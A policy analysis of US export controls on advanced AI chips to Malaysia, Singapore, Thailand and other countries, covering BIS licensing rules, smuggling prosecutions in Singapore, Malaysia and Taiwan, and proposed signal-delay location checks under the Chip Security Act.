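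TPP measures speed and doesn't account for how long a customer uses the chips. A customer who rents 2,000 H100s for a day is over the threshold, while one who rents 750 for a year is under it and gets more than a hundred times as much computing. It also matters whether an operator has to add its Chinese customers together, since ten customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold only if they were counted as a group. BIS's summary of the rule leaves this unclear, because it refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in others. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on both the threshold and the way BIS adds up computing power.

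### A new shell company under licensing and under listing

The two approaches differ most in how they treat an unknown company. Suppose someone registers a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur on Monday and orders 100 servers on Tuesday.

Under the Entity List, the company starts out unlisted. Suppliers have to look into red flags, but no list forbids the sale. Before the company can be listed, BIS has to discover it and gather enough evidence for the agencies that vote on listings. The owners can register another company in the meantime. With Megaspeed, the process took about two years.

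Under the country requirement, the new company can't lawfully receive its first server until BIS approves. Having no history now counts against it, because BIS can ask where the servers will go, who will pay for them and who will use them, and can refuse if the answers are poor. This moves the burden of proof from the government, which needs specific facts that point to a risk before it can list a company, to the applicant, which has to persuade the government that the risk is acceptable.

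In this situation a license requirement is clearly the stronger tool, but it has limits. It covers only advanced chips, while Megaspeed's listing covers every American item, even a spare network card. It also depends on the country, so a similar shell company in Japan needs no license for ordinary local use. Finally, applications rely on documents, which can be falsified. Prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants produced false leases to satisfy the company's auditors, and the same method could fool BIS if nobody visits the building, although lying on a license application is itself a crime.

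Section 744.24 is weaker against a shell company than the country requirement is, because it depends on what the supplier or operator knows. If a Singapore firm rents 1,000 H100s and passes them on to a company in Shanghai, the rule covers this as indirect access, but BIS would have to show that the operator was at least aware of a high probability that it was happening. BIS expects data centers and exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from the embargoed countries. This makes it harder for an operator that never checked to claim ignorance, but it won't help much against one that checked and recorded a convincing false answer. Operators have evidence that hardware sellers lack, such as who pays the monthly bill and where users log in from, so BIS will probably find its best cases in operators' records.

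### Objections to the rule

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises questions about BIS's ability to enforce the rule and its choice of countries, among other issues.

BIS may be able to handle the number of applications, but it has few people to review them properly. Malaysia has 117 approved data center projects. If each needed four licenses a year, that would be 468 applications, compared with the roughly 40,000 a year that BIS handled in the early 2020s. American-owned projects won't need licenses for the country requirement, although resales between local companies will add some applications. A proper review means finding out who owns the applicant, who owns its customers and whether the building exists. Delays in this work make honest buyers wait, whereas delays in adding companies to the Entity List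 let smugglers keep buying.

Some of those honest buyers will compete with American companies that don't have to wait. A Thai industry source quoted in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expects American cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google to face the least disruption. Analysts in the same article think some corporate customers may switch to those providers for more certain access to the latest chips. The industry source says Thai operators could pay more for customer checks, and some might have to delay or revise projects that depend on Chinese tenants. Chinese cloud providers in Thailand may turn to Chinese chips.

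The best defense of the exclusion is that BIS can subpoena and fine an American cloud company much more easily than a Thai one. The exclusion also applies only to the country requirement. According to BIS's summary of the rule, an American company serving Chinese customers from Malaysia still has to count the computing it provides to them. But the location of a company's headquarters is a poor measure of whether it can be trusted. The rule requires a license for an established Singaporean bank that wants 200 chips for its own use, but not for an unknown startup headquartered in Delaware.

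The four Southeast Asian countries are understandable choices, since Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand all appear in American smuggling cases and an Indonesian company bought the Blackwell chips that a Shanghai firm was to use remotely. Brazil is harder to explain because it doesn't appear in the Super Micro, Houston, Tampa or Los Angeles allegations. BIS may have unpublished intelligence, or it may want to close a route before anybody uses it.

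The rule has also started an argument about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster thinks BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about it in the rule. Operators can cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014. They can also argue that BIS would not have needed a new rule if the old ones already covered them. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which implies that the old ones did not cover everything the new one does.

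BIS, however, describes the earlier rules as requiring a license to supply chips "for" companies headquartered in China. If an operator built a data center for a single Chinese tenant and bought the chips that the tenant asked for, someone arguably supplied those chips for the tenant. The argument is much weaker for a provider with hundreds of customers. BIS generally has five years to bring a penalty case, so an operator that thought its 2023 contracts were plainly legal has reason to worry about which reading is right.

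### How the affected governments responded

Under the rule, Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It could respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status in the export control system, and could put the companies involved on the Entity List. That may be one reason the public responses from Southeast Asia have been fairly mild.

AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports a joint statement that Singapore's trade and digital ministries issued on November 17. The ministries were talking to affected companies, and to American officials about "trusted access" for Singapore firms. They said they don't condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, but they promised action only against people who break Singapore's own laws.

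Thai officials mostly played down the effect. The Commerce Ministry stressed that the rule requires licenses and isn't a ban, and said that only 0.7% of Thailand's chip imports come from the United States, according to a November 18 report in the Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026). That figure understates the rule's reach, because the rule also covers shipments to Thailand from Taiwan, where most Nvidia chips come from.

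Thailand's Board of Investment had a better argument, that the country's main digital investors are American, in bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). Reuters' *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the central bank also expected a limited impact if Thai businesses can explain their investments to the Americans, but hadn't finished its assessment.

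Malaysia has the most at stake, with nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he was also asking Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and what they mean for data centers that serve third parties.

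In parliament on December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted that American companies making chips in Malaysia may export them only to the United States. He rejected any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Most of this concerns chips leaving Malaysian factories, while the new licenses mainly concern chips arriving at Malaysian data centers. His government has been more cooperative on data centers. It told the operators of all 117 approved projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with Megaspeed or the six companies listed with it, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

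On the same day, Johari told parliament that Malaysia couldn't enforce the American rules without knowing who was importing the chips. "So, we proposed (to the US): give us a list," he said. License applications and the reports on American-owned data centers should gradually produce much of that list for new chips, but they mostly won't cover chips that arrived before November 19. US law generally keeps license information confidential, but officials can release it if they decide this is in the national interest.

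## Prosecutions and seizures in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Since early 2025, Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan have each opened their own cases over Nvidia servers. They have relied on domestic laws about fraud, trade permits and illegal exports, so they don't need the US Entity List to act against a smuggler. These laws sometimes reach people whom American prosecutors can't.

### The fraud case in Singapore

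On February 27, 2025, a day after police raids, Singapore charged three men over servers that had passed through the country on their way to Malaysia. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said at a press conference on March 3 that police had acted on an anonymous tip and not at any government's request (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He cited section 424B of the Penal Code, under which fraud carries up to 20 years in prison.

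Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), so prosecutors charged fraud. A Singapore company breaks local law if it lies to get the chips, but not just by ignoring an American license requirement. According to charge sheets quoted by ThePrint, the men falsely told Dell and Super Micro that the servers would go only to the authorized end users. Shanmugam also suspected false statements on customs papers, which would make Singapore's agencies victims too.

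Fraud law suits Singapore because companies there buy and sell many more chips than enter the country. A minister told parliament in February 2025 that the Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Even when servers never pass through Singapore for customs officers to inspect, police can read a Singapore company's emails about who will use them.

In March 2025 Singapore prosecutors told a court that the case involved $390 million of transactions, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). In July 2026 they charged four companies, three of which make up the Aperia Group. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, its finance chief and its head of sales allegedly deceived Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February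 2025 by saying that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li Ming, who allegedly controlled the fourth company, Luxuriate Your Life, is accused of posing as an employee and telling Super Micro that the company would keep the servers and lease them out.

Police also seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and blocked the sale of a house valued at S$55 million (about US$43 million). *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that Wei faces 11 charges and allegedly spent more than S$38 million in criminal proceeds on a house.

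On November 13, 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, a director of one company and chief operating officer of another. The two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, and he faces one charge for each transaction, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were benefits of Aperia's fraud. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison. Singapore has now charged five people and six companies, and their cases are still before the courts.

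Those 917 servers may be the prosecutors' best evidence. If Aperia promised to be the end user and then sold the servers to two other companies, the promise was false wherever the servers went next, so prosecutors may not have to trace any of them to China. The charges against Shi treat the servers as criminal proceeds, which means a buyer can be liable for a lie that someone else told earlier in the supply chain.

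But fraud requires a victim. If a supplier knew that its servers were going to China, and the Singapore middleman lied to no one else, it's hard to see whom the middleman defrauded.

### Malaysia's permits and the airport seizures

Malaysia has controlled the chips directly since July 14, 2025. The trade ministry's announcement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (MITI, 2025), requires a permit to export them or send them through the country. Covering transit matters because goods can pass through an airport's free trade zone without formally being imported. Malaysia still doesn't require a license to import AI chips.

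The ministry said the rule covered all high-performance AI chips of US origin, but its legal basis looks narrower. Section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 is a catch-all for goods that aren't on Malaysia's regular control list. A company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping such goods if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that somebody will misuse them. Rahmat Lim's law firm note, *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), describes the rule's purpose as restricting chips that may be used in activities relating to weapons of mass destruction. A defendant could argue that servers for an ordinary chatbot company fall outside that purpose, and a Malaysian court may eventually have to decide.

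Malaysian customs officers made their first big seizure under the new rule after inspecting the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport on June 5, 2026. They found 72 servers declared as "computer components". The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that the servers were worth 52.9 million ringgit and that sending them on to another Asian country would have required a permit under the Strategic Trade Act.

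On October 15 officers found another 30 servers in the same zone. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that they were being shipped from one Asian country to another. Customs has named neither country and hasn't said whether a tip led to the inspection. The shipper had declared the servers as electronic components and had no permit. The false description should help prosecutors if they have trouble with the argument about weapons, since it suggests the shipper had something to hide.

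The October servers were worth about $400,000 each and the June ones about $180,000, so the later shipment probably contained newer chips.

Customs suspects that one syndicate was behind both shipments. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that officials linked the syndicate to at least five cases, with seizures totalling more than 100 million ringgit. The June and October shipments account for 102.4 million ringgit, so the others were probably small. Officials called in a Malaysian firm that had facilitated the October shipment to help with the investigation, as they had done in June, but announced no charges. The public still doesn't know who ran the syndicate or who was to receive the servers.

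In November, after the Megaspeed affair became public, Malaysia's deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that local authorities would also check whether companies had already reexported chips and whether they had obeyed Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). They may find few violations of Malaysian law, because a company that sent servers to China before July 2025 didn't need this permit. Unless it lied on its customs papers, it may have broken only American law.

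### The Keelung indictment

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged nine people over the illegal export of AI servers to China, though Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight. The defendants include an Nvidia manager and two former Super Micro employees. The case concerns 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips (Stan, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, 2026).

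Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China, or roughly 600 chips if each server held the usual eight. According to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), 50 went through Indonesia and 16 went directly. The other eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, with help from a company that some defendants had set up in Japan. An attempt to export the remaining 56 failed, and they are still in Taiwan.

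Prosecutors identify the Nvidia manager among the defendants only by his surname, Chang, and call him the "key figure" who authorized the release of the chips. They say that anyone buying more than eight high-end servers must first receive a visit from company staff, and that some defendants created fake websites and falsified information to get around the restrictions. If the allegations are true, the scheme had help from inside Nvidia as well as from people who had worked for the server builder. Nvidia says it will work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations.

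Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for Chang and three others. Two Taiwanese laws that could fit the allegations carry that maximum. The Foreign Trade Act punishes people who export strategic high-tech goods to restricted destinations without permission, and the Criminal Code punishes breach of trust, in which someone who manages another's affairs betrays that person's interests. In a breach of trust case, Nvidia would be a victim, much as Dell and Super Micro are in the Singapore case.

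The Keelung case is separate from the American prosecution of Super Micro staff, and the two involve different men named Chang. The fugitive in the American case worked for Super Micro, not Nvidia. Super Micro says its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees.

Prosecutors in Keelung can trace the 56 servers still in Taiwan through the builder's records. To trace the other 74, they will need help from Indonesia and Japan, or documents the defendants left behind.

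### Inspections by consent

American officials have no power to force their way into a warehouse in Singapore or Johor. BIS export control officers, based at US embassies and consulates, arrange end-use checks with the host government and the company. In 2025 one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. If that officer visited two Malaysian data centers a week and did nothing else, visiting the country's 117 approved projects would take more than a year.

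BIS can put pressure on a government that is reluctant to allow checks. Under an October 2022 policy, if a foreign government prevents a check on a company for 60 days, BIS can start moving the company onto the Unverified List, which names foreign buyers whose honesty it couldn't confirm and restricts sales to them. After another 60 days, it can start adding the company to the Entity List. This hurts a company that wants more American goods, but has much less effect on one that was set up for a few shipments and has already received them.

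The U.S. and Singaporean governments describe their best-known joint visit, a check at Megaspeed in June 2025, differently. The U.S. Department of Justice and the Commerce Department call it an "enforcement action", while Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs calls it "voluntary". The ministry also says Singapore first learned from the visit that the Americans were interested in the company. Singapore's police had been investigating Megaspeed for four months by then.

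Local police can do much that a visiting BIS official can't do without the host country's help. On the day of the check, Singapore's police interviewed Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed, and took her passport so that she couldn't leave Singapore.

### Extradition and evidence

Getting a suspect to an American court is harder still. The United States has different legal arrangements with each of the three places:

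| Place | Extradition treaty with the US | Arrangement for sharing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes, a 1931 treaty between the US and Britain | No general treaty, but Singapore's own law allows it to help |
| Malaysia | Yes, in force since 1997 | A treaty in force since 2009 |
| Taiwan | No | A 2002 agreement between the two sides' unofficial offices |

Even with a treaty, extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. This gives American prosecutors a good reason to charge suspects with lying as well as with illegal exports. In 2020 a Canadian judge let extradition proceedings continue against Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, although Canada no longer had the sanctions on Iran that the case involved. The United States had accused her of deceiving a bank, which is fraud in Canada too. Similarly, lying to Dell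 has a clear equivalent in Singapore law, but shipping a server to China without an American license may not. In Malaysia, the permit rule is a closer equivalent to the American license requirement, at least for shipments since July 2025.

Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States, and its law generally bars extraditing its own citizens. A Taiwanese suspect who stays in Taiwan is therefore fairly safe from an American trial. A local prosecution like the one in Keelung may be the only option, even though the maximum sentence is five years, compared with twenty in the United States.

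Getting evidence from abroad is also slow. Police in two countries can exchange tips over the phone, but a prosecutor who wants to use a foreign company's records at trial usually has to go through mutual legal assistance. The prosecutor's government sends a formal request to the other government, which collects the records under its own law and returns them in a form a court will accept. Either government can refuse or take a long time.

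In the Megaspeed investigation, Singapore had trouble getting evidence from the United States. Singapore's police wanted to compare companies' declarations in Singapore with Super Micro's records in the United States, but the ministry says Super Micro "provided limited cooperation". Singaporean officials asked the US authorities for help in July 2025. They repeated the request several times from September and say they have still received little. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Huang over the suspected false declarations. They gave her a warning for misleading the police, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. She left the same day.

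Three weeks later, the United States unsealed its charges against the Super Micro staff. Singapore had still been waiting for American records when it let a suspect go. The Justice Department may have been unwilling to share Super Micro's records while it prepared its case in secret, and grand jury rules limit what prosecutors can disclose without a court's permission. Neither government has confirmed this.

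More cooperation agreements won't necessarily solve the problem. On July 24, 2026, the Singapore police and the FBI signed an agreement on online scams, cyber-enabled fraud and money laundering. Singapore Police Force (2026) praised the two agencies' record of sharing information. Less than four months later, Singapore publicly complained about the lack of American help. The two governments have since committed to discussing the case, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

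Malaysia's and Singapore's accounts are also hard to reconcile. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia where the servers went. In November 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his government had received no formal request about Megaspeed from Singapore or the United States. These statements could both be true if the earlier request was informal or concerned other companies. Whether there had been a formal request mattered because Malaysia's trade minister had just cited the lack of one as a reason for not investigating Megaspeed's Malaysian arm.

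### Why the three governments help, and where they stop

Singapore's government wants companies that sell advanced technology to trust it. "It is in our national interest to secure access to leading-edge technology," said Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade, in February 2025. But the government also does business with China and doesn't want to do enforcement work for Washington, so it keeps emphasizing that its investigations are independent. Shanmugam said it would not be "possible for any one country to deal with this by itself".

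Malaysia could lose money whether it is strict or lenient about chip smuggling. Data centers made up 43.9% of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's data center capacity serves the Chinese market, so strict enforcement could drive away many customers, but Malaysia could lose access to American chips if it is too lenient. By mid-November, banks had paused about half of the financing deals for new data centers while they waited to see what the US government would do.

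"Ours is a trading nation; we welcome investments," Anwar said that week, adding that he wanted to make sure companies followed the rules. His government introduced the permit requirement under American pressure, but it hasn't made data centers disclose their end users. That would be an obvious next step if it wanted to know which chips Chinese companies were using, but it would probably be unpopular with the operators.

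Taiwan has a security reason to cooperate that Singapore and Malaysia lack. China claims the island and has threatened to take it by force, so chips that help China's military directly endanger Taiwan. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its export control list, so Taiwanese companies now need permission to supply them. Taiwan also depends on the United States for weapons, which gives its government another reason to take American complaints seriously.

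China's government rejects the American controls and says the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies and disrupt ordinary trade. In May 2025 China's Commerce Ministry warned that anyone who helped carry out American restrictions on Huawei's AI chips could be breaking Chinese law. That warning didn't cover smuggled Nvidia servers, but it gave governments with large Chinese investments a reason to present their smuggling cases as purely domestic.

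Breaking American export law doesn't make an H100 contraband in China. For years Chinese customs officers mostly let such chips in if the importer had paid the duty. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that customs officers had begun checking Nvidia shipments much more strictly at major ports, as part of an effort to push Chinese companies toward domestic chips. Officials on either side of the border might now stop a smuggled server, though Chinese officials have shown no interest in returning it or telling American investigators where it came from.

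## The Chip Security Act and electronic location checks

Malaysia has asked Washington for a list of AI chip importers, but the list would not show where the chips are now. An electronic check could help locate them. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The best-known method is to time how long a chip takes to respond to a message, since a chip that responds very quickly can't be far from the sender. On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of an annual defense bill that includes new chip-tracking requirements. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on the bill that week.

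### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced versions of the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Cotton's version covered advanced AI chips and the computers built around them, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on these products before export. Cotton's bill would also have required exporters to report credible evidence that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

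The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 is looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has been illegally diverted, as far as is practicable with the techniques available at enactment.

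The mechanism doesn't have to be electronic. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, statements from companies and location signals from the chips as possible methods. Commerce would choose among them, so the bill could be strict or require almost nothing. A company's own statement would add very little, since prosecutors say the buyer in the Super Micro case gave false assurances of that kind.

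Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. The objection is fair, given the alleged preparations just before the Super Micro inspection. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long, though Commerce could act before they expire.

The act's text kept changing on its way into the defense bill. *Chip Security* (Huizenga, 2026), an amendment offered in June, would require Commerce to start an assessment on the day of enactment to identify ways of verifying whether a chip has been "illegally diverted or accessed". The word "accessed" could cover remote rental, which a location check can't detect.

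### From the committee to the defense bill

The committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after the court unsealed the Super Micro indictment. wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* lists the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes it as a voice vote.

In July, supporters of the Chip Security Act expected to attach it to the Senate's defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would push American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

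Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved all three on December 3, the day Jensen Huang testified before him. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a very good chance of becoming law. Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

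R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that putting the Chip Security Act in the defense bill, which runs to more than 4,000 pages, has limited debate on the proposal.

### Sponsors, Nvidia and China

The bill's sponsors said in May 2025 that the technology already existed. Outside supporters include the conservative Heritage Foundation, which calls the bill a "measured approach" in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, and the Center for AI Safety, which works on risks from advanced AI. In ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), GeoComply also supports passing the bill, but it sells location technology and could profit if the bill becomes law.

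Nvidia has been much less enthusiastic. In May 2025 Huang argued that its largest systems were too heavy to smuggle, since one weighs nearly two tonnes. According to Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025), the company was still playing down smuggling that August and said that building large data centers with smuggled chips wasn't technically or economically feasible. But at the Senate hearing in December 2026, Huang said he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes him blaming a "complicated and vast" supply chain.

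The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor and former physicist, says Nvidia was more confident in private. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarizes his interview with MIT Technology Review. He said that when he raised technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked about his account.

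Nvidia has a commercial reason not to endorse the bill, because China also objects to tracking. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia sold legally in China, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or control. A few days later it published a statement with the slogan "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." It was trying to reassure its Chinese customers while Congress debated whether to require it to add a location check.

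### How signal delay shows that a chip is nearby

The method uses the secret key that the manufacturer puts in each recent AI chip, together with a very accurate timer:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts the timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks that the signature came from the right chip.
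4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Signals in ordinary optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the time counts for only half the distance:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 5 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 500 kilometers of the landmark. It's probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment takes time to pass messages along, and the chip needs time to sign.

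A chip's owner can delay its reply, but the time the signal takes to travel sets a minimum. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal through fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds to go from a landmark server in Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen and back, whatever equipment the owner used.

How useful this is depends on how far the landmark is from China. The table uses approximate straight-line distances.

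| Landmark | Nearest part of China | Fastest possible reply from there |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan island, 1,950 km | About 20 ms |
| Bangkok | Yunnan province, 830 km | About 8 ms |
| Hanoi | Guangxi region, 140 km | About 1.4 ms |

A chip in southern Malaysia should be able to reply to a landmark server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, so the test can tolerate a lot of delay from slow equipment there. In Hanoi it can tolerate almost none, and the landmark might have to be in the same building as the chip.

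The margin also shrinks if the landmark subtracts time for signing. If it subtracts 3 milliseconds, a chip that signs almost instantly could be up to 300 kilometers farther away than the calculated distance. That error would make the test useless in Hanoi, though it wouldn't matter much in Singapore.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that fast private connections can make a chip look closer than it is. This is a problem if the landmark estimates distance from typical internet speeds, which a private line can beat, but much less so if it uses the physical maximum. Radio links and some newer fibers carry signals at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a cautious version of the test would use that figure. A reply within 5 milliseconds would then put the chip within 750 kilometers of the landmark instead of 500, which still rules out China if the landmark is in Singapore.

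A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. If a chip takes 40 milliseconds to respond to a landmark server in Singapore, it could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Singapore on a bad connection. Its owner could also be sending its traffic by a longer route. A chip that doesn't respond at all might be switched off, broken, in a crate or in China. The test can show very convincingly that a chip is where it should be, but it leaves investigators with a list of chips whose location it couldn't confirm.

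GPS would give a more exact position, but its signals are weak inside data centers, a problem discussed in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for the signal-delay method, says the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. For export controls, it's usually enough to know that the chip isn't in China.

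The method is cheap by the standards of the chip industry. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware, the basic software built into the chip, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. If the landmarks covered a million chips, running them would cost $2.50 to $12.50 a year per chip, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

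### Nvidia's optional software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. It reports data such as power use, temperature and errors, and could also indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The tool estimates location from the communication delay between the chips and servers that Nvidia runs, and this feature was due to appear first on Blackwell chips.

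Customers choose whether to install the tool. A data center company with machines in three countries might want to, but a smuggler has no reason to, so by itself the tool will mostly confirm the locations of chips that nobody suspected were smuggled. Its existence does make it harder for the industry to argue that location checks are infeasible.

BIS may not need a new law to make more use of location checks. It often attaches conditions to licenses, so it could require buyers who need a license under the November rule to run a location check and share the results. That requirement wouldn't reach American-owned data centers in the five countries, or buyers in most of the rest of the world.

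### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had already hidden location trackers in some chip shipments that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. The report, quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), relied on two people with direct knowledge of the practice. The shipments included servers from Dell and Super Micro with chips from Nvidia and AMD.

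Unlike a signal-delay check, a hidden tracker has its own power, so it can follow a crate through a warehouse or an airport while the chips inside are switched off. It also doesn't need the buyer's cooperation. But agents have to choose the shipment before it leaves, so they need a tip or some other reason for suspicion. A tracker is useful for a few weeks and a few pallets, while a signal-delay check could cover every chip that is plugged in, for years.

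Both cost less than the old way of guarding a chip shipment. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to have employees watch a production run and follow the chips to their destination.

### CSET's comparison

The most thorough comparison of the options is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

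The three researchers assessed whether physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and electronic geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They divided geolocation into GPS, signal delay, and methods that guess a chip's position from the networks it connects to. In their view, only physical inspections and signal delay currently meet all four criteria. The other methods all fall short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

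This partly conflicts with the ratings by Avellar and Grunewald, although the two groups describe some of the methods a little differently:

| Method | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | CSET's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | High | Meets all four criteria |
| Signal delay | High | Meets all four criteria |
| Sending chips in for inspection | High | Not secure enough |
| Video inspection | Medium | Not secure enough |

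Their ratings differ most on sending chips in for inspection. The higher rating seems reasonable only if embassy staff both read each chip's serial number and test its key.

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed, physical inspections and signal delay. They estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, signal delay detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did.

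This result is strong but unsurprising, because once the landmarks are running, checking another chip costs almost nothing, while another inspection requires another trip. The highest estimate for running the landmarks is $12.5 million a year, which would pay for 625 inspections at a made-up price of $20,000 each. For the same money, the landmarks could check every connected chip in the world each day.

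Ten million scenarios can also make the result look more certain than it is, because they all depend on the same model and the ranges chosen for it. The result doesn't mean that signal delay would catch most smuggled chips. Feldgoise says the method has "serious limitations", and he and his colleagues would keep physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on leads. Avellar and Grunewald would likewise use signal delay as the first line of detection and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

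CSET recommends that BIS start by letting companies use any method that meets all four criteria. This approach leaves room for better technology and is stricter than the March version of the bill, which seems to allow weaker methods.

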